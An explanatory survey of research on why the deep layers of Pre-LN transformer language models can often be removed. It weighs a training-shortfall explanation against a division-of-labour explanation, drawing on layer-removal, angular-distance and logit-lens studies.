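# Pre-layer normalization as an explanation for removable deep layers in transformers

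## Where normalization sits in a transformer, and two explanations of removable layers

Large language models predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Nearly all of them are transformers, which are stacks of layers that share one design but have different learned weights. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) studied openly released models with 32 to 80 layers. They could delete roughly half the layers of Llama-2-70B, one of the largest, before its scores on question-answering tests collapsed. Most of the removable layers are deep in the network, towards the output.

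This result is strange because a deep layer takes about as much computation to train and run as an early one. There are two competing explanations. The first is that normalization, a rescaling step inside every layer, is usually placed where it lets the running total of layer outputs grow until late layers barely change it, and training never makes proper use of those layers. The second is that late layers do useful work, such as small corrections or the later steps of a computation, but question-answering tests require little of it.

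### Inside a layer

A transformer represents each token by a vector of d numbers, where d runs to several thousand in a large model. Every layer computes an output from the vector and adds it on. The running total is the residual stream. Gromov and colleagues write the stream at the end of the network as a plain sum with one term per layer:

final vector = x₀ + f₀(x₀) + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here x₀ is the vector for the token itself, xₗ is the stream as it enters layer l, and fₗ(xₗ) is what layer l adds. Each layer's term depends on the earlier terms, because the layer takes their sum as its input.

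The sum makes the network easier to train. Training adjusts the weights using gradients, the derivatives of the prediction error with respect to each weight. Without the sum, gradients pass through a long product of weight matrices and easily shrink toward zero or grow extremely large. The sum gives them a direct route from the output back to the first layers, as Figliolia and Millidge (2026) explain in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*.

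Each layer has two sublayers, and each sublayer adds its output to the stream. The attention sublayer moves information between positions in the text. It computes a query, a key and a value vector for every position, then compares each query with the keys to get weights that sum to one. Its output at each position is the weighted average of the values, softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or "feed-forward network") sublayer processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

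Layer normalization brings a vector to a standard size. For a vector v whose entries have mean μ and standard deviation σ,

LN(v) = γ · (v − μ)/σ + β,

where γ and β are learned. Many recent models use a cheaper variant, RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction of the mean: it divides v by the root mean square of its entries, so that the result has length √d, and multiplies by a learned gain. In both versions the original length of v drops out. A vector and the same vector ten times as long give the same result.

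### Two places for the normalization

Write F for either sublayer and x for the stream that enters it. The original transformer of 2017 normalizes after the addition, and this is Post-LN:

x ← LN(x + F(x))

Pre-LN moves the normalization to the input of the sublayer:

x ← x + F(LN(x))

A layer applies its rule twice, once for attention and once for the MLP. Post-LN returns the stream to a standard size after every sublayer. Under Pre-LN, sublayers only add to the stream, and a single normalization at the end prepares it for the prediction. Pre-LN also removes information about the stream's size from each sublayer's input. Figliolia and Millidge note that two streams with the same direction but different sizes produce nearly the same sublayer output. That output can change the direction of the smaller stream considerably while barely affecting the larger one.

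Pre-LN became standard because it is easier to train. Post-LN networks need a warm-up, during which the learning rate (the size of each training step) starts near zero and rises slowly. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, trained a Post-LN network to translate German into English. It scored about 34 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, with the warm-up and 8.45 without it. They proved for a simplified network that, before any training, Post-LN makes the gradients near the output large, while Pre-LN keeps them well behaved. Without a warm-up, their Pre-LN networks reached comparable results in less time. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026), which proposes a replacement for Pre-LN, describes Pre-LN as the default in most large language models.

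The first sign that this stability can come with worse performance appeared in the same year as the proof. *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared the two designs across 15 training settings for translation. Pre-LN converged in all 15 and Post-LN in only 8, but Post-LN beat Pre-LN in 7 of those 8.

To find out why, Liu and colleagues calculated the share of a sublayer's result that comes from the sublayer itself, which is the variance of F's output divided by the variance of the sum x + F. Suppose every sublayer adds an independent output of equal variance, as is roughly the case in an untrained network. Under Pre-LN the variances add up, so after i sublayers the newest one contributes 1/i of the total. Under Post-LN the stream returns to variance 1 after each sublayer, so the newest share stays constant, at one half if the new output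 is as large as the stream. The group then tracked a closely related quantity in trained translation models with 12 sublayers. Pre-LN layers came to depend more on their own outputs during training, but at the end they still depended on them less than Post-LN layers did. The group concluded that if a layer barely changes the stream, adding another layer does little more than widen the last one, and so Pre-LN "restricts the network from being too deep".

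The same shares explain the stability. Liu and colleagues showed that a small random change to all the weights shifts the network's output by an amount proportional to the sum of the shares. For 100 sublayers, that sum is about 5 under Pre-LN (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on) and 50 under Post-LN with shares of one half. The weak influence of late layers and the ease of training therefore have the same cause, so strengthening late layers may bring back some of the instability. However, the derivation holds for untrained networks, and the fit was looser when the group used real training updates instead of random changes.

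### How to measure what a layer contributes

The most direct test is layer removal, which deletes layer l and passes its input straight to layer l+1. That layer then computes fₗ₊₁(xₗ) instead of fₗ₊₁(xₗ₊₁). Gromov and colleagues point out that this mismatch should generally do harm, but it does little if xₗ and xₗ₊₁ are almost the same vector. Some groups briefly retrain the shortened network, which Gromov and colleagues call healing, and others test it as it stands. This matters when comparing results, because removal without retraining measures how much the finished network depends on a layer, whereas after retraining the remaining layers may have taken over some of the removed layer's function.

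Angular distance compares the stream at two depths without deleting anything. It is the angle between the stream entering layer l and the stream n layers later, as a fraction of 180 degrees:

d(xₗ, xₗ₊ₙ) = (1/π) · arccos( xₗ · xₗ₊ₙ / (‖xₗ‖ ‖xₗ₊ₙ‖) )

Angular distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 0.5 for vectors at a right angle and 1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. A layer whose output is at a right angle to the stream and a tenth as long turns the stream by 5.7 degrees, an angular distance of about 0.03. Gromov and colleagues measure the angle at the last token of each text, the only position whose vector depends on the whole text, and average over many texts. The Block Influence score in *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is one minus the cosine of the angle, averaged over tokens, and gives much the same information for a single layer.

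Angular distance ignores changes in length and does not show whether a change in direction affects the prediction. A turn of a few degrees may leave the predicted next token unchanged or switch it from one candidate to another.

Performance drop is the change in a test score P when layer l goes:

ΔP = P(without layer l) − P(full model)

With accuracy as the score, harm gives a negative number, so a "small drop" is a value near zero. Perplexity needs no test questions. It is the exponential of the average prediction loss per token,

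perplexity = exp( −average of log p(correct next token) ),

and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 20 has the same average loss as one that guesses evenly among 20 tokens. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions depends only on which option comes first, whereas perplexity reflects every shift in probability. The two can come apart: Gromov and colleagues found that the loss of healed models rose slowly and evenly through the very region where accuracy fell off a cliff. Whether a layer is "removable" therefore depends partly on the measuring instrument.

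### The two explanations

*ShortGPT* and the study by Gromov and colleagues both appeared in March 2024. A revision of *ShortGPT* connects layer redundancy with pre-normalization. Gromov and colleagues left open whether current training fails to use the deeper layers properly or a model stores its knowledge in the shallow layers.

In December 2024, Li, Yin and Liu argued for the first explanation in *Mix-LN*. They treated removable layers, which others had seen as a chance to compress models, as a "training shortfall" and named Pre-LN as its root cause. In February 2025, Sun, Song and colleagues gave the phenomenon its name in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*. They defined it as deep layers contributing "significantly less (but not nothing)" to learning and representation.

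According to the training-shortfall explanation, the stream grows with depth under Pre-LN, so each late layer adds proportionally little to it. The layer's derivative approaches the identity matrix, and the layer ends up doing almost nothing. Figliolia and Millidge, who favour this explanation, argue that weight decay, a commonly used penalty on large weights, discourages training from making the late outputs larger to compensate, because larger outputs need larger weights. A sublayer also cannot match the size of its output to the stream token by token, because normalization has removed the stream's length from its input, so it can get the size right only on average.

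Under the division-of-labour explanation, a network that works well should show small changes in its late layers. Early layers retrieve stored knowledge, and later ones refine a prediction that is already roughly right, much as a numerical method takes smaller steps near the solution. Figliolia and Millidge grant that the data may reflect such refinement. Gromov and colleagues reach a similar view, with knowledge in the shallow layers and "higher-level computations such as mathematical reasoning" in the deep ones.

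Nothing prevents both from being partly true, but they lead one to expect different things in three kinds of test.

One test is to train two networks that differ only in where the normalization sits. If Pre-LN makes deep layers removable, the deep layers of the other network should be harder to remove, and that network should also predict better because it uses capacity that Pre-LN leaves idle. The division-of-labour explanation gives no reason to expect the removable layers to move, since both networks learn to predict the same text and that task should determine the order of the work. A new normalization could also lower perplexity while leaving the deep layers as removable as before. This result would fit neither explanation neatly, and the improvement would need some other cause, such as steadier training.

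**Tasks that need many steps.** If deep layers carry out the later stages of a computation, removing them should ruin arithmetic or programming but spare the recall of facts. The strong form of the training-shortfall explanation, in which deep layers do nothing, predicts little harm on any task. Early removal results count against this strong form. Men and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers and found that scores on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (programming) approached zero in many cases. These results are still compatible with a weaker form, in which deep layers do little but not nothing. They could also occur without any layer having specialized in reasoning, because an answer to a mathematics problem runs over many tokens, and a slight loss of precision at each can add up to a wrong answer. Accumulated error can't explain every result, because Gromov and colleagues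 found that any amount of removal also hurts HellaSwag, where the model only picks the most likely ending of a short passage. But HellaSwag hardly requires many steps of reasoning either.

*SiameseNorm* (2026) proposes a design that periodically normalizes the main stream, and reports an experiment that bears on both of these tests. Deleting single layers from such a network raised its loss more than deleting them from a Pre-LN network, and the effect was pronounced on arithmetic. This would be expected if Pre-LN had been limiting layers suited to sequential work, which would combine the two explanations. A larger loss after removal can also mean that a network is more fragile, so the result supports this combined explanation only if the intact model also performs better.

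Li and colleagues predicted before their experiments that deep layers would be weak in Pre-LN networks but would stay effective or even improve in Post-LN networks. If the division-of-labour explanation is right, the set of removable layers should change with the test, so a layer that is not needed for trivia questions may be essential for arithmetic.

Under either explanation, deleting a layer alters the input of every layer after it, so an early deletion disturbs more of the network than a late one. Gromov and colleagues derive from this alone that deep layers should be easier to remove from any residual network. So a Pre-LN model's tolerance for losing its deep layers is only weak evidence that Pre-LN is the cause. Post-LN models provide a better test, because the training-shortfall explanation predicts that their early layers should be easier to remove, even though deleting those layers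 disturbs more of the network. Li and colleagues found that the early layers were the removable ones in BERT-large, an older Post-LN model.

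## Removing layers from released models

The removal experiments that started the debate date from 2024 and used models such as Meta's Llama 2. Later groups repeated them on newer models and with harder tests, and the early results now look less general.

### How many layers can go

Men and colleagues deleted the layers with the lowest Block Influence scores on ordinary text (books) and did not retrain. They deleted 10 of the 40 layers in Llama-2-13B and tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on school and professional subjects where guessing among the four options earns 25%. The intact model scored 55.0. They report a score for the shortened model of 52.2 in their text and 54.69 in their results table, a small loss either way. Across 13 tests, the shortened model kept about 92% of the intact model's average score, though this slightly overstates how much ability it kept, because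 guessing also earns points on most of these tests.

Gromov and colleagues deleted the contiguous block of n layers whose input and output had the smallest angular distance between them. They then repaired the network by training small add-on matrices on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text, compared with the 2 trillion tokens used to train Llama 2 originally.

As Gromov and colleagues removed more layers, the MMLU score stayed almost flat and then dropped suddenly to the level of guessing. The drop came after they had removed 45 to 55% of the layers from the Llama 2 models, 35% from Mistral-7B, 25% from Microsoft's Phi-2 and 20% from Alibaba's Qwen models. All of these models use Pre-LN, yet the share of layers they can lose differs by more than a factor of two, so something besides normalization placement must matter. Gromov and colleagues suggest that small models have fewer parameters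 to spare because they train on more text relative to their size, or that deeper models can lose more layers.

Healing, the retraining done after layers are removed, improved MMLU accuracy only modestly. It mainly affected the prediction loss, which without healing jumped to the level of random guessing at about the same point where MMLU accuracy fell to that level. A cruder method, deleting the deepest layers except the very last one, worked nearly as well with healing but failed quickly without it. Gromov and colleagues infer that the retraining repairs the join between the two remaining parts and adds no new knowledge.

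Sun and colleagues removed one layer at a time, without retraining, from Llama 2, DeepSeek and Qwen3 models. Past about the 18th layer, they could delete almost any single layer with little effect on the MMLU score, which sometimes rose. Deleting an early layer did much more damage. Larger models had more layers that could be removed individually. The effect is not limited to 2024 models, since Qwen3 appeared in 2025. However, removing one layer out of several dozen is a small change, and layers that are dispensable individually may not be dispensable together, because each may make up for the loss of another.

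### The last layer

In nearly every model, the last layer is an exception to the finding that deep layers can be removed. Gromov and colleagues found that blocks containing it change the residual stream about as much as any block of the same size, and they advise never dropping it. Men and colleagues removed the last layer of Llama-2-7B, then each of its sublayers separately, and measured perplexity on 100 book excerpts. Removing the whole layer raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Removing only the attention sublayer raised it to 7.65, and removing only the MLP raised it to 12.35, so nearly all of the effect comes from the MLP.

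This contradicts their derivation, in which deeper layers change the stream less. They propose that the last MLP acts as part of the classifier that turns the stream into next-token probabilities. If they are right, training can give a late layer a large influence when it has a specific function, even where the stream is large. This counts somewhat against the training-shortfall explanation, at least the version in which the size of the stream alone makes late layers weak. It leaves open why the layers just before the last one contribute so little.

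### Models with a different design

Mamba and RWKV are language models that replace a transformer's attention with a running summary of the text, updated at each token. Men and colleagues removed about a quarter of each model's layers. Mamba-2.8B kept 90% of its average score and RWKV-7B kept 73%. The Mamba figure is hard to interpret because the intact model scored 26.29 on MMLU, barely above chance, so that score had little room to fall. On HellaSwag, where both models started well above chance, Mamba fell from 61.84 to 52.38 and RWKV from 65.98 to 39.73.

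Men and colleagues conclude that redundant depth is universal among current language models. Their experiment only rules out attention as the cause. They point out that both designs normalize the input of each layer. If pre-normalization causes weak deep layers, both designs should have them.

A released Post-LN model makes a better comparison, but few large ones exist. Li and colleagues used BERT-large, a 24-layer model that Google released in 2018. They deleted its layers one at a time and tested it on SQuAD, in which the model marks the words in a passage that answer a question. Deleting a layer from the first half had little effect on the score, and deleting layer 2 or 3 improved it slightly. Deleting a late layer lowered the score much more. Llama-2-7B showed the reverse pattern on MMLU, where deleting layers 20 to 30 caused almost no loss, while deleting early layers caused a substantial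 drop.

BERT and Llama-2-7B differ in much more than normalization. Li and colleagues name training data, activation functions (the nonlinear step in the MLP) and context length. The training tasks also differ, since BERT learned to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides, whereas Llama learned to predict the next token from the text before it. Llama-2-7B also has about 20 times as many parameters, and Gromov and colleagues found that tolerance for layer removal varies with model size.

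The choice of test may matter most. BERT can do SQuAD only after fine-tuning on it, which may itself make the late layers more important. The deep layers of Llama models matter unusually little on MMLU, and the late layers might have appeared more important on a mathematics test. Still, the comparison shows that removable layers are not always the late ones. To find out whether normalization is the reason, Li and colleagues also trained small models that differ only in normalization.

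### Choosing an answer and writing one

Removing layers harms a model's writing more than its ability to choose among given options. Men and colleagues also tested four models on XSum, in which the model writes a short summary of a news article, after removing about a quarter of each model's parameters. Two were Llama 2 models, and two were from the Chinese company Baichuan.

| Model | MMLU, intact | MMLU, shortened | XSum, intact | XSum, shortened |
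|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 45.39 | 43.96 | 19.40 | 0.67 |
| Llama-2-13B | 55.00 | 54.69 | 23.45 | 17.59 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 53.87 | 45.77 | 20.82 | 0.04 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 59.50 | 52.11 | 25.02 | 15.14 |

The two smaller models' summaries became worthless, though their MMLU scores held up fairly well. The larger models kept most of their XSum scores. Men and colleagues suspect that errors accumulate as a model generates text and that larger models are less affected by them. They also report a collapse on C3, a Chinese reading test, but their table shows Llama-2-7B's C3 score falling only from 43.56 to 39.62, so the evidence for a collapse comes from XSum. Replacing the deleted layers with small MLPs and retraining raised Llama-2-7B's XSum score to only 4.89.

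MMLU can miss serious damage. Men and colleagues repeated the removal on a version of Llama-2-7B with weights stored at low precision. Removing 9 of its 32 layers raised the perplexity from 8.03 to 40.78, but the MMLU score barely changed, going from 43.17 to 43.35. A fivefold increase in perplexity means the model predicts text much less well, so the flat MMLU curves of 2024 are weak evidence that the deleted layers had been doing nothing.

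Gromov and colleagues tried to find out what the deep layers are for. Removing any number of layers from Llama-2-70B lowered its GSM8K score, whereas its MMLU score stayed flat over a long range of removal. They considered two explanations, that the deep layers are needed for reasoning or that they are needed whenever a model writes many tokens before it answers. To test this, they had the model write out its reasoning on MMLU before choosing an option. The scores again stayed flat as layers were removed, so the group favoured the reasoning explanation.

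This control is weaker than it looks. The intact model scored about 69% on MMLU when it answered directly but only about 43% when it reasoned in writing first. The written steps were evidently not helping, so damage to them may not have lowered the score much.

### Does a small change to the stream mean a small role?

Both 2024 groups chose layers by how little they change the direction of the residual stream. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a poor guide to importance. They prove that for any labelled set of distinct texts and any small number ε, one can build a transformer that answers every item correctly but gets every item wrong once the layer with the lowest Block Influence is deleted. That layer's Block Influence, which they call the cosine-similarity score, is exactly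 ε.

In this construction, the crucial layer writes a tiny signal into the stream, and later layers amplify it until it determines the answer. The other layers make large changes in dimensions of the stream that don't affect the answer, so their scores are high although they do nothing useful. This proves that such networks exist, but how often training produces anything similar is an empirical question.

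Hinostroza and colleagues tested whether a score based on cosine similarity predicts how much accuracy a model loses when a layer is deleted. They deleted each of 28 middle layers in turn from the openly released models Mistral, Pythia and OLMo, and measured accuracy on ten datasets. Accuracy tended to be lower after deleting layers with higher scores, with a correlation that was moderate in Pythia (R = −0.46), weak in Mistral (−0.23) and very weak in OLMo (−0.15). They left out the first two and last two layers, which are plainly important. This probably lowers the correlation, but the importance of those layers isn't in dispute. When they ranked the layers by score and by accuracy loss, the ranks matched exactly in 6.2% of cases, compared with 3.6% expected by chance.

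In the most striking case, deleting layer 16 of OLMo cut accuracy by 66% on average and reduced the model to guessing on a set of difficult science questions, even though that layer barely changes the direction of the residual stream. This is evidence against using cosine similarity to measure a layer's importance. It leaves open whether the deepest layers do much, because layer 16 is only halfway up the 32-layer network.

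Hinostroza and colleagues also found that a layer's importance depends heavily on the task. Deleting layer 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on a mathematics dataset and by about 1% on a programming dataset. Deleting layer 23 of Mistral made it about 25% better at the mathematics and 6% worse at the programming. Cosine similarity rates the layers much the same on every dataset, so it misses these differences. The differences fit the division-of-labour explanation, but it explains less well why a trained network would contain a layer that makes it worse at mathematics.

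The group then repeated the test of Gromov and colleagues on Llama-3-8B. When they chose layers by cosine similarity, scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag again fell early. When they instead chose layers by measured accuracy on each task's training questions, HellaSwag accuracy stayed above 75% with 22% of the layers removed (the intact model scores 79%), and the GSM8K score hardly changed after two deletions. The finding that any removal harms reasoning was therefore partly a result of removing the wrong layers. But this method selects layers that are unnecessary for one task, checking again after every deletion, so a layer it removes may be essential for something else.

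Choosing layers by cosine similarity does work well in some conditions. When web text guides the removal of a quarter of Llama-3-8B's layers, the model averages about 60% on eight tests with cosine similarity and about 50% with the accuracy-based method. Healing, or retraining after removal, also eliminates most of the difference between the methods when a quarter of the layers are removed. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, cosine similarity left a score of 59.6 after healing, against 60.5 for the accuracy-based method, and removing a random quarter did nearly as well. When half the layers were removed, the differences were larger, with scores of 42.2 for the accuracy-based method, 31.2 for cosine similarity and 20.5 for random removal.

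If a model can recover through retraining after losing almost any random quarter of its layers, then the 2024 results with healing don't show that the deep layers in particular are idle. However, Hinostroza and colleagues retrained more generously than Gromov and colleagues did. They trained on the task itself and used its test score to pick the best of up to ten passes.

### Long chains of reasoning

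A GSM8K problem takes a few lines of working, whereas reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, and longer thinking normally makes them more accurate. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) deleted one to three layers from two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B. They tested the models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, letting them think for 512 to 8,192 tokens.

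With one layer removed, Qwen3-8B still improved with longer reasoning. With two or three removed, its accuracy dropped sharply and longer reasoning barely helped. s1.1-7B lost much of the benefit after one deletion. In their introduction, Wang and colleagues say that Qwen3-8B's performance on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, collapses after a single deletion. But in their later results, the model with one layer removed still solved 48% of these problems at the longest reasoning setting, averaged over three removal methods. At about 10% of layers removed, however, one of the methods brought the AIME24 score close to zero, while the MMLU score had declined only gradually.

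Many of the damaged models repeated themselves. Wang and colleagues counted a text as looping if any run of 30 tokens appeared in it at least ten times. When they removed layers by Block Influence, the share of looping texts from Qwen3-8B rose from 0.1 to 0.4 with one layer gone and to 1.0 with two. When they merged neighbouring layers instead, Qwen3-8B looped no more than the intact model did. Retraining on up to 10,000 worked solutions nearly eliminated the loops but did not restore the lost accuracy, and the accuracy gap to the intact model widened as the thinking got longer.

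Length alone could account for much of this. Suppose a damaged model makes an error at one token in 5,000, and any such error ruins the answer. It would complete 96% of 200-token answers without an error, but only 20% of 8,000-token answers. A layer could then contribute very little at each token, as the training-shortfall explanation holds, and still be necessary for long reasoning.

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) ran a test in which errors could not build up this way. They asked models for the result of sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and looked only at the first token of the answer, with no working beforehand. Deleting a single layer near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B still lowered accuracy substantially, and the layers that mattered for the sums were largely those whose removal lowered GSM8K scores. In Qwen2.5-7B, deleting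 layer 23 of 28 sharply increased unbalanced parentheses in code. A program with a missing parenthesis will not run, but most benchmarks hardly test the narrow skill of tracking parentheses.

These cases support the idea that layers have different functions, but not the simple version in which shallow layers store facts and deep layers reason. The layers that mattered most for mathematics and code were in different places in different models. Removing some deep layers of Llama-3.1-8B had minimal effect even on these tasks, as did removing some early layers of Qwen2.5-7B. Removing any single layer mostly did little harm to summaries on XSum, so the collapse that Men and colleagues saw probably required removing several layers at once.

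Shrestha and colleagues also tested how much performance shortened models could recover by training them on the intact models' own solutions to GSM8K problems. Removing layers cut Llama-3.1-8B's score from 79.3% to 0.9%, and retraining raised it to 51.5%. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 89.4% to 2.1% and recovered to 65.2%. Mistral-7B, which scored 46.1% intact, reached only 11.3% after retraining. On multiple-choice tests, however, a shortened Llama regained about 90% of its original performance after more general retraining. The remaining layers can evidently take over part of the lost function, but retraining on a few thousand examples doesn't restore all of it.

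Even much longer retraining may not restore the accuracy lost by removing layers. Nvidia made the released model Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth by removing half the layers from a larger model and retraining the rest on about 94 billion tokens. After Shrestha and colleagues trained it further, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K and still did not recover the original model's accuracy on simple sums. They treat this result as only suggestive, because Nvidia used a different method to choose the layers and reports better results after additional training on mathematics and code.

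Wang and colleagues also deleted the layers of s1.1-7B one at a time and tested each version on AIME24. Almost every deletion lowered the score, including most of those among the last nine layers. s1.1-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-7B with additional training on long reasoning, and Shrestha and colleagues had found layers in Qwen2.5-7B that were not needed for GSM8K. Far fewer layers were therefore removable from nearly the same network when the task required long reasoning.

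## Measuring what deep layers do in released models

Deleting a layer and retesting the network shows whether the network still performs well without it, but not what the layer does. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) recorded how each layer changes the residual stream, then skipped layers to see which later computations changed. Most of their measurements come from Llama 3.1 70B, a Pre-LN model with 80 layers, on ten random GSM8K problems. They repeated the main measurements on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 405 billion parameters and on three Qwen 3 models. They chose mathematics because earlier studies had found that removing layers reduces performance on it the most.

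### How much each layer adds

Csordás and colleagues first divided the length of what a layer adds by the length of the stream that enters it:

relative contribution of layer l = ‖fₗ(xₗ)‖ / ‖xₗ‖

In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio is fairly steady through the first half of the network. It drops sharply near the middle and stays low until the last few layers, where it rises again. The drop is largest for the attention sublayers. The 8B and 405B models show much the same pattern.

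The growing sum alone would not produce such an abrupt drop. The 1/i share that Liu and colleagues calculated for untrained networks falls quickly at first and then slowly. Between the 80th and 81st sublayers, in the middle of this model, it falls by about 1%. A sudden drop at mid-depth must therefore come from training. Training can also make late outputs larger. In GPT-2 XL, an older Pre-LN model, the stream's length grows by about 4.5% per layer and some weights grow exponentially with depth, according to *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*.

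The direction of a layer's output relative to the residual stream also changes at mid-depth. Csordás and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between what a layer adds and the stream it adds to. A value near zero suggests that the layer adds something new, a negative value suggests that it erases part of what is there, and a positive value suggests that it strengthens what is there. In Llama 3.1 70B, the first layer has a value near zero. The values are then mostly positive for a short stretch and mostly negative for the rest of the first half. They turn positive near the middle, at about the depth where the layers' contributions shrink. The results for the other Llama and Qwen models were consistent with this pattern.

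This reading of the signs is approximate. Networks probably store more features than the stream has dimensions, so features overlap. Also, if a layer erases one feature while writing another, the measure registers only the erasing. Still, the measure is more informative than the cosine similarity between the streams before and after a layer, which the Block Influence score uses. In Llama 3.1 70B, that similarity is very high at every depth, often close to 1.

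### Skipping one layer at a time

To find out which layers depend on which, Csordás and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. Run a prompt through the model and record the stream xₗ entering every layer.
2. Run the same prompt again, but pass the input of layer s straight to layer s+1. Record the altered streams x̄ₗ.
3. For every later layer l, compare what it adds in the two runs: ‖fₗ(xₗ) − fₗ(x̄ₗ)‖ / ‖fₗ(xₗ)‖.
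4. Compare the two sets of output probabilities, y and ȳ, by the distance ‖y − ȳ‖.
5. Take the largest value of each measure over all tokens and prompts.

In step 3, a result of 0 means that layer l adds exactly what it added before, and a result of 1 means that the change is as large as the original output. Csordás and colleagues took the maximum because the model might need some late layers only rarely.

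Skipping a layer in the second half affected later layers much less than skipping one in the first half, but changed the output probabilities about as much. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the late layers do important work, but mostly independently of each other.

They then separated a layer's effects on the current token from its effects on future ones. They picked a random position in the text, skipped the layer only at tokens up to that position, and measured the effects only at later tokens. Layers in the second half had barely any effect on computations at future tokens, except for a few at the very top. Second-half layers also affected future predictions much less than first-half layers did. A version of the 70B model trained further to follow instructions showed the same contrast.

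Some decline with depth is unavoidable in this test. One position can influence another only through attention, so layer l's output can reach future tokens only through the attention sublayers above it. The last layer has none above it, so it cannot affect future tokens in any transformer. But a layer halfway up Llama 3.1 70B still has about 40 attention sublayers above it, so a shortage of them doesn't explain why the effect disappears so early.

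These results rule out the strong training-shortfall explanation, in which deep layers do nothing. They are also hard to reconcile with a division of labour in which late layers perform the last steps of a long calculation, because each step would need the previous step's result. If late layers do have a distinct job, they can mostly do it in parallel.

Both effects are maximums over tokens. The effect on later layers is small even at the most affected token, which is strong evidence that late layers rarely build on each other. The large effect on the prediction is weaker evidence that late layers matter, because a single sensitive token could produce it and late layers may matter little for most tokens.

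A small addition to the stream can change a prediction considerably while barely affecting later layers. The stream in Llama 3.1 70B has 8,192 entries, so the final normalization gives it a length of about 90 (√8192), ignoring the learned gain. Suppose a late layer adds a vector 3% as long as the stream and at a right angle to it. The normalized stream then moves by about 2.7. The model scores each token by taking the dot product of the normalized stream and that token's output vector. If the output vectors of two candidate tokens differ by a vector of length 1, and the stream moves exactly in that direction, the gap between their scores changes by 2.7 and the odds between them change by a factor of about 15 (e^2.7). The next layer's input differs by only 3%, so its output would normally change little.

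The test on future tokens also leaves out one way late layers affect later tokens. Both runs use the same text, so skipping a layer cannot change any word in it. When a model writes its own solution, a late layer that changes one token also changes the input for every token after it. Late layers can therefore have almost no direct effect on future tokens and still be necessary for GSM8K, where the answer depends on the steps the model has written.

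### The prediction at intermediate depths

Csordás and colleagues used the logit lens to see what the second half of the network does to the current token. This method applies the final normalization and output matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if the network ended there. This gives provisional next-token probabilities. They compared these with the final probabilities using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and the overlap between the five most likely tokens in each.

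In Llama 3.1 70B, the provisional prediction starts to approach the final one near the middle of the network, as the KL divergence between them falls and their overlap rises. At about the same depth, the layers' contributions shrink, the contributions' cosine similarity turns positive, and effects on future tokens fade. Csordás and colleagues infer that the second half of the network mainly refines next-token probabilities.

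A poor provisional prediction from the logit lens doesn't prove that an early layer lacks the answer, because the layer may hold it in a form that the output matrix cannot decode. The tuned lens reduces this problem by training a small adapter for each layer that translates its stream into the form used at the end of the network. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* and found that an ordinary Pre-LN model with 1.7 billion parameters reached its final accuracy on one simple reasoning task by layer 18, before the last layer.

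Refinement mostly adjusts exact probabilities, which would explain why perplexity can rise sharply after layer removal while multiple-choice scores change little. Csordás and colleagues find it surprising that models use half their layers to match probabilities closely, since most practical tasks depend only on the few most likely tokens. But pretraining optimizes for this accuracy, so an efficient network might also use many layers for it.

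### Do harder problems use deeper layers?

If late layers carried out the later steps of a calculation, problems with more steps should make more use of them. Csordás and colleagues summarized the use of depth in a single number, the depth score. They defined the importance eₗ of layer l as the effect of skipping it on the later layers at future tokens, averaged over those layers. The depth score is the average layer index, weighted by importance:

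d = (1·e₁ + 2·e₂ + … + L·e_L) / (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_L)

In a ten-layer network whose layers are all equally important, the depth score d is 5.5. If only the first five layers matter, and matter equally, d is 3. Late layers can be useful even when d is low, because the score measures only effects on future tokens and so gives almost no weight to a layer that only refines the current prediction.

Csordás and colleagues calculated the depth score on two datasets with known difficulty. MATH grades its mathematics problems by level, and MQuAKE contains questions that require linking several facts, such as where the author of a certain book was born. They used 20 random examples for each difficulty level or number of facts, and the depth score did not rise as the problems got harder. The Qwen 3 models gave the same result.

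They also tested individual calculations by erasing tokens partway through the network. At a chosen token and layer, they replaced the residual stream with an average over many texts, which removes the information about that token, and checked whether the answer changed. In a basic arithmetic problem, Llama 3.1 8B's answer depended on all the numbers until about the middle of the network and hardly on any of them afterwards. If the model calculated step by step, its answer should depend on the numbers for later steps until deeper layers. The result for a question with two linked facts was less clear, but they again found no sign of useful computation on the inputs in the second half of the network.

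This agrees with the removal experiments of Shrestha and colleagues, in which a layer near the middle of the same model was important for simple sums. It is also evidence against the idea that the deepest layers do the reasoning, at least for arithmetic. However, a hard problem may need a longer written solution without needing more computation at each token, in which case the depth score would not rise with difficulty. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the models solve hard problems without using more depth.

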